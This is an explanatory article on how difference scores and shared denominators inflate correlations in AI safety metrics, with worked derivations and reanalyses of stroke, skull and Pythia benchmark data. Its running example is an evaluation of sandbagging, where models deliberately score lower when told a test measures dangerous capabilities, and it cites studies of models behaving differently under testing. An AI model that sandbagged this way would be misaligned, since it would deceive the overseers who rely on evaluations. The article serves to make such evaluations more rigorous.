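# Spurious correlations from difference scores in AI safety metrics

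## Difference scores, and why their correlations can mislead

A difference score is one measured score minus another. Many AI safety metrics are difference scores or closely related ratios, such as the gap between a model's performance in two test conditions, the capability it loses through safety training, or the accuracy it loses when a user tricks it into answering a forbidden question. Researchers often correlate such a metric with another property of the models, most commonly their general capability. If that property is one of the scores in the subtraction, part of the correlation comes from the arithmetic and would appear even among models that do not differ in the trait of interest. This is called mathematical coupling. Tu (2016) explains in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* that it occurs when an analyst correlates two variables and one contains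 all or part of the other.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether capable models hide what they can do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as having a capability but deliberately performing below it under evaluation, and distinguishes this from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. The evaluator gives twenty models the same 100 questions twice, first without comment and then with a note on each question that the test measures dangerous capabilities, so that a high score could count against the model. (*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment with a very similar pair of conditions.) The evaluator subtracts each model's second score from its first and calls the result the sandbagging gap. Across the twenty models, the gap correlates with capability at 0.5, and the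 evaluator concludes that capable models hide more.

The capability figure is the score on the plain questions, which is also one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. If a model scores high on those questions for any reason, including luck, both its capability figure and its gap go up. The evaluator has therefore partly correlated a number with itself. Capable models may still hide more, but a correlation of 0.5 is not much evidence of that until someone works out how large a correlation the overlap would produce alone.

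### Why evaluators subtract

A second measurement is useful because a low score under the warning note could mean either that the model held back or that it did not know the answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies to act in certain ways under specific conditions. They complain that many supposed tests of honesty reward a model for knowing more facts. Subtracting the ordinary score should remove the effect of capability and leave the propensity.

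A single averaged score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in test-like settings and ordinary use, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential*. Suppose one model shows some behaviour every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary use, and another shows it half the time in both. Both models average one half, but the difference between settings is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Studies of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often on a narrow task) also subtract scores. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compare each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, to avoid attributing existing bad behaviour to the fine-tuning.

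These reasons support measuring twice more strongly than they support keeping only the difference. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, points out that a difference contains no information beyond what its two components hold when considered together. Subtraction fully removes the effect of ability only if ability raises both scores by the same amount, and even then the errors in both scores remain in the difference.

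### Scores, errors and correlations

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently each time. For this reason, Vishwarupe and colleagues define a score as an expected value, the average over all the answers a model might give. A real test samples only some of those answers, to some of the possible questions. Measurement error is the part of an observed score that would change if the evaluator repeated the test with new questions or new answers. For example, a model whose long-run success rate is 60 percent will score within about 5 points of 60 only two times out of three on a test of 100 right-or-wrong questions. Domingues and colleagues report that most studies of misbehaviour after fine-tuning use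 fewer questions than this, from about fifty down to fewer than ten, and that the resulting rates depend on which questions are used.

From here on, X is the baseline score, measured in the ordinary condition or before an intervention. Y is the score in the other condition, and D = Y − X is the difference. The sandbagging gap is X − Y, or −D. Reversing a difference changes the sign of its correlations but not their size.

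Here are five invented models, each with the same true ability in both conditions. None of them sandbags, so X and Y differ only through measurement error.

| Model | True ability | X | Y | Gap (X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 2 | 58 | 57 | 60 | −3 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| 4 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 5 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 1 |

Variance measures how widely scores spread. It is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by the number of models minus one. The average of X is 60 and the distances are −2, −3, −2, 1 and 6. Their squares add up to 54, so the variance is 54/4 = 13.5. The variance of the gap, calculated the same way, is 6. Covariance measures whether two columns move together. Its formula is the same, except that it uses the product of each model's distances in the two columns instead of a squared distance. For X and the gap, the covariance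 is 14/4 = 3.5. It is positive because models above average on X tend to have larger gaps.

The correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so it always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the units. Here r = 3.5/√(13.5 × 6) = 3.5/9, or 0.39. An r of 0 means there is no straight-line relation between the columns, and an r of 1 or −1 means all the models lie exactly on a line.

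So the gaps consist entirely of error, yet they correlate at 0.39 with capability. This happens because each error in X enters both the capability column and the gap column unchanged, and in this example nothing else connects the two. The errors in X are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and their variance is 3.5, the same as the covariance between capability and the gap. If the evaluator had used Y to measure capability, the same answers from the same models would have given a correlation of −0.29, and the evaluator would have reported that capable models hide less.

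Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores, across models, that comes from real differences between the models. True ability in the table has a variance of 10, so the reliability of X is 10/13.5, or about 0.74. The reliability of the gap is zero. The difference between two fairly reliable scores can therefore be useless as a measurement and still correlate with other variables.

### Pearson's meaning of "spurious"

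The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897 for indices, meaning ratios of body measurements. He called a correlation between indices spurious if it would be found even "when the absolute values of the organs have been selected purely at random" (quoted in Frets, 1937, *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*). *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) retells his illustration. A biologist divides the lengths of thigh bones and shin bones by the length of the upper arm bone, and expects a high correlation between the two ratios to confirm that the bones belong together. The correlation is high even though an imp has secretly shuffled the bones between skeletons.

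Anthropologists had noticed that longer heads have a lower head index, which is breadth as a percentage of length. Among the men in Frets's data, the correlation between length and index was −0.43. Several researchers, including Frets, had explained this by compensating growth, in which a head that grows more in one dimension grows less in another. Frets then listed the breadths in reverse order, so that each length was paired with the breadth of a different head, and recalculated the correlation. It was −0.70, stronger than for the real heads. Subtracting this from the original correlation gives +0.27. The subtraction is only a rough correction, since correlations do not generally add up in this way, but it leaves no negative correlation for compensating growth to explain. If anything, long heads were slightly broader than expected from the arithmetic alone.

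Measurement error can create patterns as well as blur them. O'Meara and Beaulieu examined the repeated finding that evolution seems to run faster over short spans of time. Biologists had divided an amount of change by a length of time to get an evolutionary rate, then plotted the rate against that same length of time. In the largest of five datasets, with 5,886 observations, a fitted curve accounted for 86.9 percent of the variation. When the two researchers shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time spans, the fit still accounted for 85.6 percent on average.

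Today "spurious correlation" usually means something else, such as coincidence. Hrabač and Trkulja (2020) discuss an example in *Of cheese and bedsheets*, a chart in which cheese consumption rises alongside the number of people who die tangled in their bedsheets. With only twenty models, two unrelated measures will have a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in twenty. A single outlying model can be enough to produce a correlation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* shows r rising as one extra point moves away from nineteen uncorrelated ones. Testing more models guards against coincidence but does not reduce the inflation caused by coupling. With two thousand models, the evaluator would get the same inflated figure, and its greater precision would make it look more reliable.

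Or people may mean confounding, where some third thing causes both of the quantities. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, have an example in which confounding and coupling sit side by side. A large population raises a country's economic output and also its carbon emissions, so population confounds the relation between the two. Now divide both by population. Output per head and emissions per head each contain population by construction, and would do so even if population had no effect on anything. For language models, the computing power used in training is an obvious confounder, since it raises many scores at once. That is a fact about training. The presence of X in X − Y is a fact about the formula. (Pearson muddied the water himself by also using "spurious" for correlations that come from mixing dissimilar groups,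 in a passage that the lecture slide *Pearson’s Shock* reproduces. Pooling several families of models carries that risk too.)

Berrie and colleagues stress that coupled correlations are neither erroneous nor biased in statistical terms, and that the harm comes when someone reads them as cause and effect. G. Udny Yule went further in the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, arguing that if the causes under study act directly on the ratio, then the ratio is the natural quantity and the correlations between the raw measurements are the misleading ones. The same could hold for a difference. Training might conceivably give models a disposition to drop a certain number of points whenever a test looks dangerous, and the difference would then be the right thing to study. That case has to be argued from knowledge of the models, because the correlation itself doesn't help decide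 it.

In every case, the correlation should be compared with the expected null correlation, the value that shared terms and measurement error would produce if the claimed relationship did not exist. This is the modern version of Pearson's request that researchers always state how much of a correlation was spurious. The expected null correlation is often far from zero. In one of Tu's examples, which covers 47 gum lesions before and after surgery, the initial depth of the pocket correlated at 0.354 with the percentage improvement. The expected null correlation was 0.63, and the observed value was significantly lower, so the deeper pockets had improved proportionally less. Testing the correlation against zero would have seemed to give good evidence that they had improved proportionally more.

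### Four kinds of shared term

The simplest case of a shared component is a difference correlated with one of its own parts, such as the sandbagging gap with baseline capability. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021) note in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* that a difference keeps information from both of its parts and will tend to correlate with either. They trace the point to P. D. Oldham, who showed in 1962 that the correlation averages about 0.71 in size when the two scores are unrelated and have similar spread.

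Dividing two scores by the same quantity can make them correlate. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports that a reasoning score and a truthfulness score correlate at −0.989 across eight models of one family, but at +0.963 after both are divided by model width (the size of a model's internal vectors). Amin concedes that a shared, growing denominator can induce a positive correlation, and cites a separate measurement without ratios as support. The denominator has to vary between models to have this effect. Dividing every score by the same constant only changes the units, as *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* points out against overly broad readings of Pearson.

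Two scores can also share a condition for counting a case, which is harder to spot because it need not involve subtraction or division. The MASK honesty test compares what a model states under pressure with what it believes, and the matching accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. If a model gives inconsistent answers when asked neutrally, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief, so the case cannot count as a lie or as an accurate belief. This consistency check therefore affects both scores, making a model with shaky knowledge look somewhat less accurate and somewhat less inclined to lie.

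Finally, several comparisons may share one baseline. Domingues and colleagues fine-tune each of eight models on thirteen datasets and measure each model's thirteen shifts in behaviour from the same baseline. If the baseline test happens to underestimate a model's bad behaviour, all thirteen shifts will be too large. Part of the apparent agreement among the thirteen results will then come from this shared error.

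### The order of work

Anyone checking such a correlation should first write both quantities as formulas in the raw scores, including the rules for which cases count, and look for a term that occurs in both. For the twenty models, capability is X and the gap is X − Y, so the shared term is X. The next step is to calculate the expected null correlation, which requires the variances of X and Y, the correlation between them and some estimate of measurement error. The observed correlation should then be tested against that value instead of against zero. Only after this test should the analyst decide whether the difference score is adequate or whether it is better to model X and Y separately. A remedy chosen before these steps may not remove the shared term. For example, a popular remedy is to divide the gap by X to express it as a share of what the model can do, but this puts X into the metric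 a second time.

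## Working out the correlation a difference has with its own parts

The correlation between a difference and its baseline depends on how widely the models' scores spread on X and Y, measured by the standard deviations sX and sY, and on the correlation r between X and Y. Anyone with the two columns of scores can calculate all three.

### The derivation

Covariance works term by term. Since D = Y − X, the covariance of D with X is the covariance of Y with X minus the covariance of X with itself. The covariance of Y with X equals r·sX·sY, by the definition of a correlation, and the covariance of X with itself is its variance, sX². So

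cov(D, X) = r·sX·sY − sX²

The variance of D comes from the variance sum law, which Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, use for the same purpose in medical trials. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

var(D) = sX² + sY² − 2·r·sX·sY

Now divide the covariance by the standard deviations of D and X. One sX cancels, leaving

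corr(D, X) = (r·sY − sX) / √(sX² + sY² − 2·r·sX·sY)

We can check this with the five invented models from the earlier table. Their variances are 13.5 for X and 12.5 for Y, and the covariance is 10. The covariance of D with X is 10 − 13.5 = −3.5, the variance of D is 13.5 + 12.5 − 20 = 6, and the correlation is −0.39. This is the earlier figure with its sign reversed, because the table used X − Y.

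If X and Y have equal spread, the formula simplifies to −√((1 − r)/2). This gives −0.71 when r is 0, −0.50 when r is 0.5 and −0.32 when r is 0.8. The exact value at r = 0 is −1/√2, which is Oldham's 1962 result. Random numbers are enough to reproduce it. In *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) drew fifty random pairs to stand for people's performance before and after brain stimulation. The "before" and "after" scores correlated at −0.04, but the "before" scores correlated with the change at −0.67 (p < 0.001).

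If the gap is defined as X − Y, all of these correlations become positive. *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a page from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, uses this definition and so gives +0.71 for unrelated scores. It also states that the correlation is always between 0 and 0.71 when the spreads are equal, but this is true only if r is not negative. As r approaches −1, the correlation approaches 1.

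The correlation of D with Y is (sY − r·sX) divided by the same square root. When the spreads are equal, this is +√((1 − r)/2), which is the same size as the correlation of D with X but has the opposite sign. This is why the finding for the five models reversed when Y stood for capability.

### When one score spreads more than the other

Equal spread is a special case, and the correlation is sensitive to departures from it.

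| r | sY half of sX | sY equal to sX | sY twice sX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.89 | −0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | −0.96 | −0.16 | 0.82 |

The sign of the correlation depends on the numerator, r·sY − sX, which is positive only when r exceeds sX/sY. Since r cannot exceed 1, Y must have a larger standard deviation than X for the correlation to be positive. Clifton and Clifton give the correct formula but print this ratio upside down. With r = 0.8 and sY half of sX, the correlation would be positive under their printed condition, but the formula gives −0.89.

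Unequal spreads can push the correlation close to −1, as research on stroke shows. The proportional recovery rule holds that most patients regain a fixed proportion of the function they lost, and its supporters have often cited strong correlations between first scores and improvement. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) showed that these correlations become extreme when patients' final scores vary much less than their first ones. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed one dataset in which the variance of recovering patients' final scores was only 0.07 times that of their first scores, and r was 0.59. The formula then gives −0.97. First scores account for 94 percent of the variance in improvement but only 35 percent of the variance in final scores, even though the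 errors in predicting the two are the same.

The same thing would happen in a sandbagging test if the warning note lowered every model's score to about 25 percent, the guessing rate on four-option questions. The gap would be roughly X − 25 and would correlate almost perfectly with X. Capable models would really lose more points, because they started further above 25 percent.

Oldham regarded a change in the spread of scores as evidence that something real had happened between the two measurements, and based his corrected test on it. Goldsmith and colleagues accept the argument but add that a ceiling on the scale can also narrow the spread. A disposition to hide ability is therefore only one possible explanation for the change.

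### Two differences with one baseline, and a variable from outside

Suppose evaluators test the same models after two different interventions, giving scores Y₁ and Y₂, and subtract the same baseline from both. The covariance of the two differences is

cov(Y₁ − X, Y₂ − X) = cov(Y₁, Y₂) − cov(Y₁, X) − cov(X, Y₂) + var(X)

If all three scores are independent and have the same variance s², only the last term remains, and it equals s². Each difference has variance 2s², so the differences correlate at s²/(2s²) = 0.5, which makes two interventions with nothing in common seem to affect the same models.

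The correlation is still 0.5 when the scores correlate with one another, as benchmark scores usually do. If every pair correlates at r, the covariance becomes (1 − r)s² and each variance becomes 2(1 − r)s², which is twice as large. Suppose fine-tuning had moved every model by the same true amount on each of the thirteen datasets that Domingues and colleagues used, and the errors were independent with equal variance. Any two of the thirteen columns of shifts would still be expected to correlate at 0.5 across models. Lengthening every test equally would not change this, but lengthening only the baseline test would lower the correlation. If the baseline test had four times as many questions as each later test, its error variance would be a quarter as large and the correlation would fall to 0.2.

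Often the other variable is not a component at all. Let Z be some outside property of the models, such as the computing power used in training. Then

cov(D, Z) = cov(Y, Z) − cov(X, Z)

So if either component correlates with Z, the difference will too, unless both components have the same covariance with Z. Suppose computing power correlates at 0.8 with X and 0.6 with Y, and X and Y correlate at 0.7 and have equal standard deviations. The correlation between D and computing power is then (0.6 − 0.8)/√0.6, or −0.26, although more computing power goes with higher scores in both conditions. Tennant and colleagues warn of this reversal in health research, where an exposure can correlate positively with the values at both times but negatively with the change.

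Errors in X and Y should be unrelated to computing power, so measurement error alone does not create this correlation. But the gap can correlate with computing power even when the trait does not. Suppose the warning note makes every model hold back one correct answer in five. If ten times the computing power adds 10 points to X, it adds 8 to Y, so the gap widens by 2 points even though the tendency to hold back stays the same.

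### Real differences and shared errors

The formula for corr(D, X) uses observed scores, so it mixes two sources of correlation. To separate them, write each observed score as a true score plus an error: X = T + e and Y = U + f. If the errors are independent of the true scores and of each other,

cov(D, X) = cov(U − T, T) − var(e)

The term cov(U − T, T) is the covariance between the models' true differences and their true baselines. It is negative if models with higher true baselines tend to have lower true differences. The term −var(e) comes only from the test's measurement error and is never positive.

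Researchers disagree about whether the real part should be called "spurious". Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, argue that coupling between true scores is merely notation. If C stands for the change, Y − X, then the correlation of X with Y − X is the correlation of X with C, and no term appears twice. The ordinary correlation of X with Y can be rewritten as the correlation of X with X + C, which now looks coupled. Neither rewriting changes any value, so a repeated letter cannot by itself make a correlation misleading.

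They are right about the arithmetic. If true performance with the warning note is unrelated to true performance without it, and equally spread, the correlation between baseline and change would be −0.71 even on a perfect test, and models with high baselines would in fact lose more. But the lack of relation between the two performances would then be the remarkable result. Reporting the correlation as "capable models hide more" suggests a motive that the data do not support. Goldsmith and colleagues, who also defend the recovery rule, use −0.71 rather than 0 as the comparison value when r is 0.

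Chong and colleagues agree that shared error is a real problem, because renaming the variables does not remove it. They simulated patients whose true first scores lay between 0 and 100 and whose true recovery was unrelated to those scores. Adding errors with a range of 50 points to the first scores produced a correlation of about −0.2, and a range of 100 points produced about −0.5. They expect real stroke data to contain less error than this and conclude that the effect is usually small.

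Shared error can also reverse the sign of a real correlation. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, simulated children whose true body mass index at age five correlated at +0.6 with their true gain by age ten. The correlation between the measured values was too low, and more so as the error grew. In their high-error scenario, the error and the true values at age five both have a standard deviation of 1.2 units, and the true gains have a standard deviation of 1. The measured covariance is the true covariance minus the error variance, 0.72 − 1.44 = −0.72, which makes the expected correlation about −0.2.

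The same problem has occurred in real trials. Chiolero and colleagues note that many studies of blood-pressure drugs found the largest falls in patients with the highest initial pressure, which led to the conclusion that the drugs were more potent for them. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

### Models with identical gaps

To see how much correlation error can produce in an AI evaluation, suppose every model has the same true gap. The real part of the covariance is then zero, and any correlation between D and X comes from error. Let the true baselines have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (a variance of 25), and let accuracy be near 50 percent in both conditions. For now, each model answers its own random set of questions in each condition, which keeps the errors independent.

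At 50 percent accuracy, a single right-or-wrong question has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging over n questions divides this by n, and converting to percentage points multiplies it by 10,000, so the error variance of a score is 2,500/n. With 100 questions it is 25, the same as the true variance. Half of the variance in X is then true variance, so X has a reliability of 0.5.

Because X and Y have the same true differences between models and the same amount of error, r is also 0.5. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, derive a general expression for r in this kind of model, and it reduces to the reliability when the true change does not vary. The expected correlation between D and X is therefore −√((1 − reliability)/2).

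| Questions per condition | Error variance of each score | Reliability of X | Variance of D | corr(D, X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.50 | 50 | −0.50 |
| 400 | 6.25 | 0.80 | 12.5 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 5 | −0.21 |

For these models the correlation is −√(50/(n + 100)), which shrinks toward zero slowly as n grows. Reducing its size to 0.1 takes 4,900 questions in each condition. The correlation also depends strongly on how much the models differ. If the true baselines had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 5, the correlation with 100 questions would be −0.22. A comparison of closely matched leading models is therefore more affected than one that runs from very weak models to very strong ones.

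Chong and colleagues' reassurance about stroke data does not apply to the 100-question test. The test's error variance equals the true variance, as it does in their simulations when the errors range over 100 points, the largest baseline error they report.

When D is regressed on X, the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of X, which equals the reliability minus 1. The slope is −0.5 with 100 questions, −0.2 with 400 and −0.09 with 1,000. Fontanari and Santos show that it stays the same if the true gaps vary from model to model for reasons unrelated to capability. The correlation weakens, however, because D then contains variation unrelated to X. With 100 questions, it goes from −0.50 to −0.41 if the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. So if true gaps are unrelated to true baselines, error produces the strongest correlation when the gap is constant.

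Slopes and correlations are easy to confuse. Lega and colleagues apply the slope formula to a correlation in an example where 40 percent of the variance in X is error. With a constant true gap, the slope would be −0.40, but the correlation would be −0.45.

### Asking the same questions twice

Most evaluators, including the one with the twenty models, use the same questions in both conditions. This makes the errors in X and Y correlate, so they partly cancel in the subtraction.

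If X and Y are measured on the same questions, a set of questions that happens to suit a model raises both scores together, so the effect cancels out in D. The randomness in sampling answers is independent for each measurement, so it remains in D.

Let c be the share of the error variance that the two conditions have in common. The variance of D falls from 2·var(e) to 2(1 − c)·var(e), and the covariance of D with X falls in size from var(e) to (1 − c)·var(e). With a constant true gap, the correlation becomes

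corr(D, X) = −√((1 − reliability)(1 − c)/2)

The value of c depends on how consistently a model answers. Suppose the warning note changes nothing, and each model has a 90 percent chance of success on half of all possible questions and a 10 percent chance on the other half, with the halves differing from model to model. The variance per question is 0.25, of which 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 comes from chance in the answers and 0.16 from the draw of questions. So c is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, and reusing the questions weakens the correlation on a 100-question test from −0.50 to −0.30. If every model had a 50 percent chance on every question, c would be 0 and reusing the questions would not help. D would have no error at all if every model always gave the same answer to the same question.

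The cancellation is weaker if the warning note changes which questions a model finds hard. Reusing questions also doesn't change the correlation between two differences that share a baseline, if every pair of scores shares the same fraction of its error. The covariance and variances of the differences shrink by the same factor, so the correlation remains 0.5.

The figure of 2,500/n somewhat overstates the error that matters for a correlation. Evaluators usually give all the models the same test, so an easy set of questions raises every score, and a rise that is equal for all models adds nothing to the spread between them.

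Under the assumptions of the 90-and-10 example, the evaluator with twenty models and 100 questions should expect a correlation of about +0.30 between the gap X − Y and capability, even if no model sandbags. The evaluator found +0.50, but twenty models are too few to distinguish that from +0.30 with any confidence.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model in the constant-gap example, with 100 questions per condition and independent errors, scores 10 points above average on X. Half of the variance in X is error, so on average half of this lead is luck and the true lead is 5 points. The luck does not carry over to Y, so on average Y is only 5 points above its own mean and the gap X − Y looks 5 points larger than it really is.

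This is regression to the mean, and sorting the models into groups does not avoid it. Lega and colleagues split their fifty random cases at the median of the first score. The low group appeared to improve and the high group appeared to decline, each by 0.58 standard deviations of the change (p = 0.008 for both). Over many repetitions, the size of the change approaches 0.68 standard deviations.

In the constant-gap example, regression to the mean and mathematical coupling produce the same correlation, but either can occur without the other. Even with perfect measurement, coupling produces a correlation of −0.71 when the two true scores are unrelated and have equal spread. Tennant and colleagues also treat Oldham's result as distinct from regression to the mean. Fontanari and Santos point out that regression to the mean still affects a plot of Y against X, which has no repeated term. In the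 100-question example, measurement error makes the slope of that plot 0.5, although the slope between the true scores is 1.

The term "regression to the mean" is used in different ways. Chiolero and colleagues apply it to the effect of any imperfect correlation between repeated measurements, which would include correlation weakened by real changes in the models' ranking as well as by error.

If evaluators pick the models with the highest X for closer study, those models' gaps will on average look too large, even if nobody calculates a correlation. Evaluators can remove this excess by running the baseline test again on the chosen models and using only the new score in the gap.

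## Working out the correlation that a common denominator produces

Dividing two scores by the same quantity makes them correlate for much the same reason as subtracting the same baseline from both. If x, y and z are unrelated across many cases, the ratios x/z and y/z still rise and fall together, because a large z makes both ratios smaller and a small z makes both larger.

### Pearson's formula

Pearson found an approximate formula for this correlation. It uses the coefficient of variation, v, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a quantity with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3 has a v of 0.1. For unrelated x, y and z,

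r = vz² / √((vx² + vz²)(vy² + vz²))

The formula follows from the earlier result for two differences with one baseline. Let x be its mean times (1 + a), y its mean times (1 + b) and z its mean times (1 + c), where a, b and c are relative deviations. If the deviations are small, (1 + a)/(1 + c) is close to 1 + a − c, so x/z is approximately a − c and y/z is approximately b − c, apart from constants. If x, y and z are uncorrelated, the covariance of these two differences is the variance of c, which is vz², and their variances are vx² + vz² and vy² + vz². If x, y and z are correlated, the covariance has the same four terms as before, with relative deviations in place of scores.

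When all three coefficients are equal, r is 0.5, as it is for two differences. Real measurements often come close to this. An exercise in *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* uses Pearson's data on skulls, with coefficients of 3.89 percent for breadth, 3.50 for height and 3.24 for length. The formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length, even if each breadth, height and length comes from a different skull picked at random.

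The correlation gets stronger as the denominator varies more relative to the numerators. If x and y have the same v and z has twice that, r is 0.8. It rises to 0.9 if z has three times their v, and to 0.99 at ten times. When x and y hardly vary, each ratio is nearly a constant divided by z, so the two ratios correlate almost perfectly.

The correlation also depends on the averages of the numerators. For unrelated x, y and z, the covariance of x/z and y/z is the mean of x times the mean of y times the variance of 1/z. It is zero if either numerator averages zero, and negative if the two averages have opposite signs. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, describes two people who independently measure the same series of objects. There may be little correlation between their errors, but a considerable one once they express the errors as percentages of the size observed.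 By the formula above, that requires both observers to have some tendency to read too high or too low.

### Dividing benchmark scores by model width

The correlations that Amin reports for reasoning and truthfulness come from Pythia, a family of eight language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained all eight on the same data in the same order, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

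The raw correlation of −0.989 contains no shared term. Larger Pythia models do better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA, and across eight models in order of size, any steadily rising score will correlate strongly and negatively with any steadily falling one. Amin calls this an "alignment tax", although it has nothing to do with safety training. Amin then divides both scores by each model's width relative to the smallest model's and gets +0.963. Amin interprets this to mean that the two abilities cooperate once width is taken into account, and only appear to conflict because a narrow output layer squeezes them together.

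The calculation is easy to repeat with the widths that Biderman and colleagues list and the benchmark scores in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), a study of how results on different tests depend on scale. These may not be exactly the scores Amin used, and the table omits the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the pattern is the same.

| Parameters | Width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag ÷ relative width | TruthfulQA ÷ relative width |
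|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 27.17 | 47.51 | 27.2 | 47.5 |
| 160 million | 768 | 31.39 | 44.34 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 41.29 | 40.95 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 49.65 | 38.94 | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 60.66 | 35.56 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 67.05 | 35.19 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| 12 billion | 5,120 | 70.26 | 33.00 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

Across these seven models, the raw scores correlate at −0.99 and the divided scores at +0.96. The sign changes because width grows tenfold while a percentage cannot go above 100. The HellaSwag score starts at 27.17, so the largest model would have to score 272 percent to keep the divided score level. A perfect score of 100 would become only 10 after division. The last two columns must therefore both fall from the first row to the last, however capable the models are.

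To find the expected null correlation, combine the numbers at random, as Pearson's imp did with the bones. Pairing every HellaSwag score with every TruthfulQA score and every width gives 343 combinations, and across them the two divided scores correlate at +0.87. (Pearson's formula gives 0.90. It is slightly off here because the widths have a v of 0.76, which is too large for the approximation.)

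Random pairing doesn't account for the real rise in HellaSwag scores with width. To allow for that, we can keep the real HellaSwag scores and set every model's TruthfulQA score to 40, so that the TruthfulQA scores carry no information about the models. Dividing both sets of scores by width then gives a correlation of +0.97, slightly higher than with the real TruthfulQA scores. Other divisors can have the same effect. Numbering the seven models from 1 to 7 in order of size and dividing by those numbers gives +0.99.

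So we should expect a correlation of +0.96 whether truthfulness falls with size, stays constant or varies at random. The sign also flips in the four other families Amin tested: from −0.428 to +0.926 in OPT, −0.981 to +0.995 in BLOOM, −0.983 to +0.996 in Cerebras and −0.982 to +0.985 in GPT-Neo. This adds little, because larger models within a family are generally wider too, so the same arithmetic applies. Amin says that a new family in which the division failed to reduce the negative correlation would weaken the theory. But when widths grow this much, such a failure is very unlikely even if the theory is wrong.

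The shared denominator, which Amin concedes is a possible cause, is therefore enough to explain the whole reversal. As separate support, Amin measures how closely a model's internal vectors for reasoning prompts point in the same direction as those for truthfulness prompts. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, this similarity falls from 0.725 to 0.639 when the vectors pass through the output projection, the step that turns them into scores for possible next words. With a wider projection, it rises to 0.805.

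A common denominator cannot have produced these figures, so the measurement is independent of the artefact. But similarity between internal vectors is not the same as benchmark scores improving together, and almost any new projection will change the angles between vectors. The drop also appeared at only one of the three model sizes for which Amin reports the comparison. At 410 million parameters, where Amin finds that better reasoning comes with worse truthfulness, the projection increased the similarity by 0.15. Amin's explanation is that the squeeze happens only near the size where the relationship changes sign. If so, the squeeze may be a real feature of the 1-billion-parameter model, but it does not explain a negative correlation that extends from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

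### Dividing one change by another

Amin's main measure, "local coupling", is also a ratio, the change in TruthfulQA between two neighbouring model sizes divided by the change in HellaSwag. A negative value means one score rose while the other fell. Amin reports that local coupling starts negative in most families and becomes positive above a critical size, about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia (95 percent interval 2.9 to 13.4 billion).

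Consecutive values of this ratio share a model. If three models in a row have truthfulness errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the two changes contain the errors e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. If the original errors are independent with equal variance s², these differences each have variance 2s² and their covariance is −s², so their correlation is −0.5. Dividing each difference by a fixed positive number does not change the correlation. A local coupling that is too high will therefore tend to be next to one that is too low.

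The last three rows of the table show how large the effect can be. From 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters the coupling is −0.37/6.39, or −0.06, and from 6.9 to 12 billion it is −2.19/3.21, or −0.68. That looks like a sharp deterioration. Now suppose the 6.9-billion model had scored one point lower on TruthfulQA. The two values become −0.21 and −0.37, and most of the deterioration disappears. (The coupling is negative at every step in this table, including the last one, which lies above Amin's critical size. Amin uses one particular scoring rule for TruthfulQA, called MC1, and a difference in scoring may be the reason.)

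A large denominator makes the ratio much more stable. Amin reports that between the 1-billion and 7-billion versions of OLMo, another model family, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1, which gives a coupling of zero. A one-point error in either TruthfulQA score would change the coupling by only 0.07.

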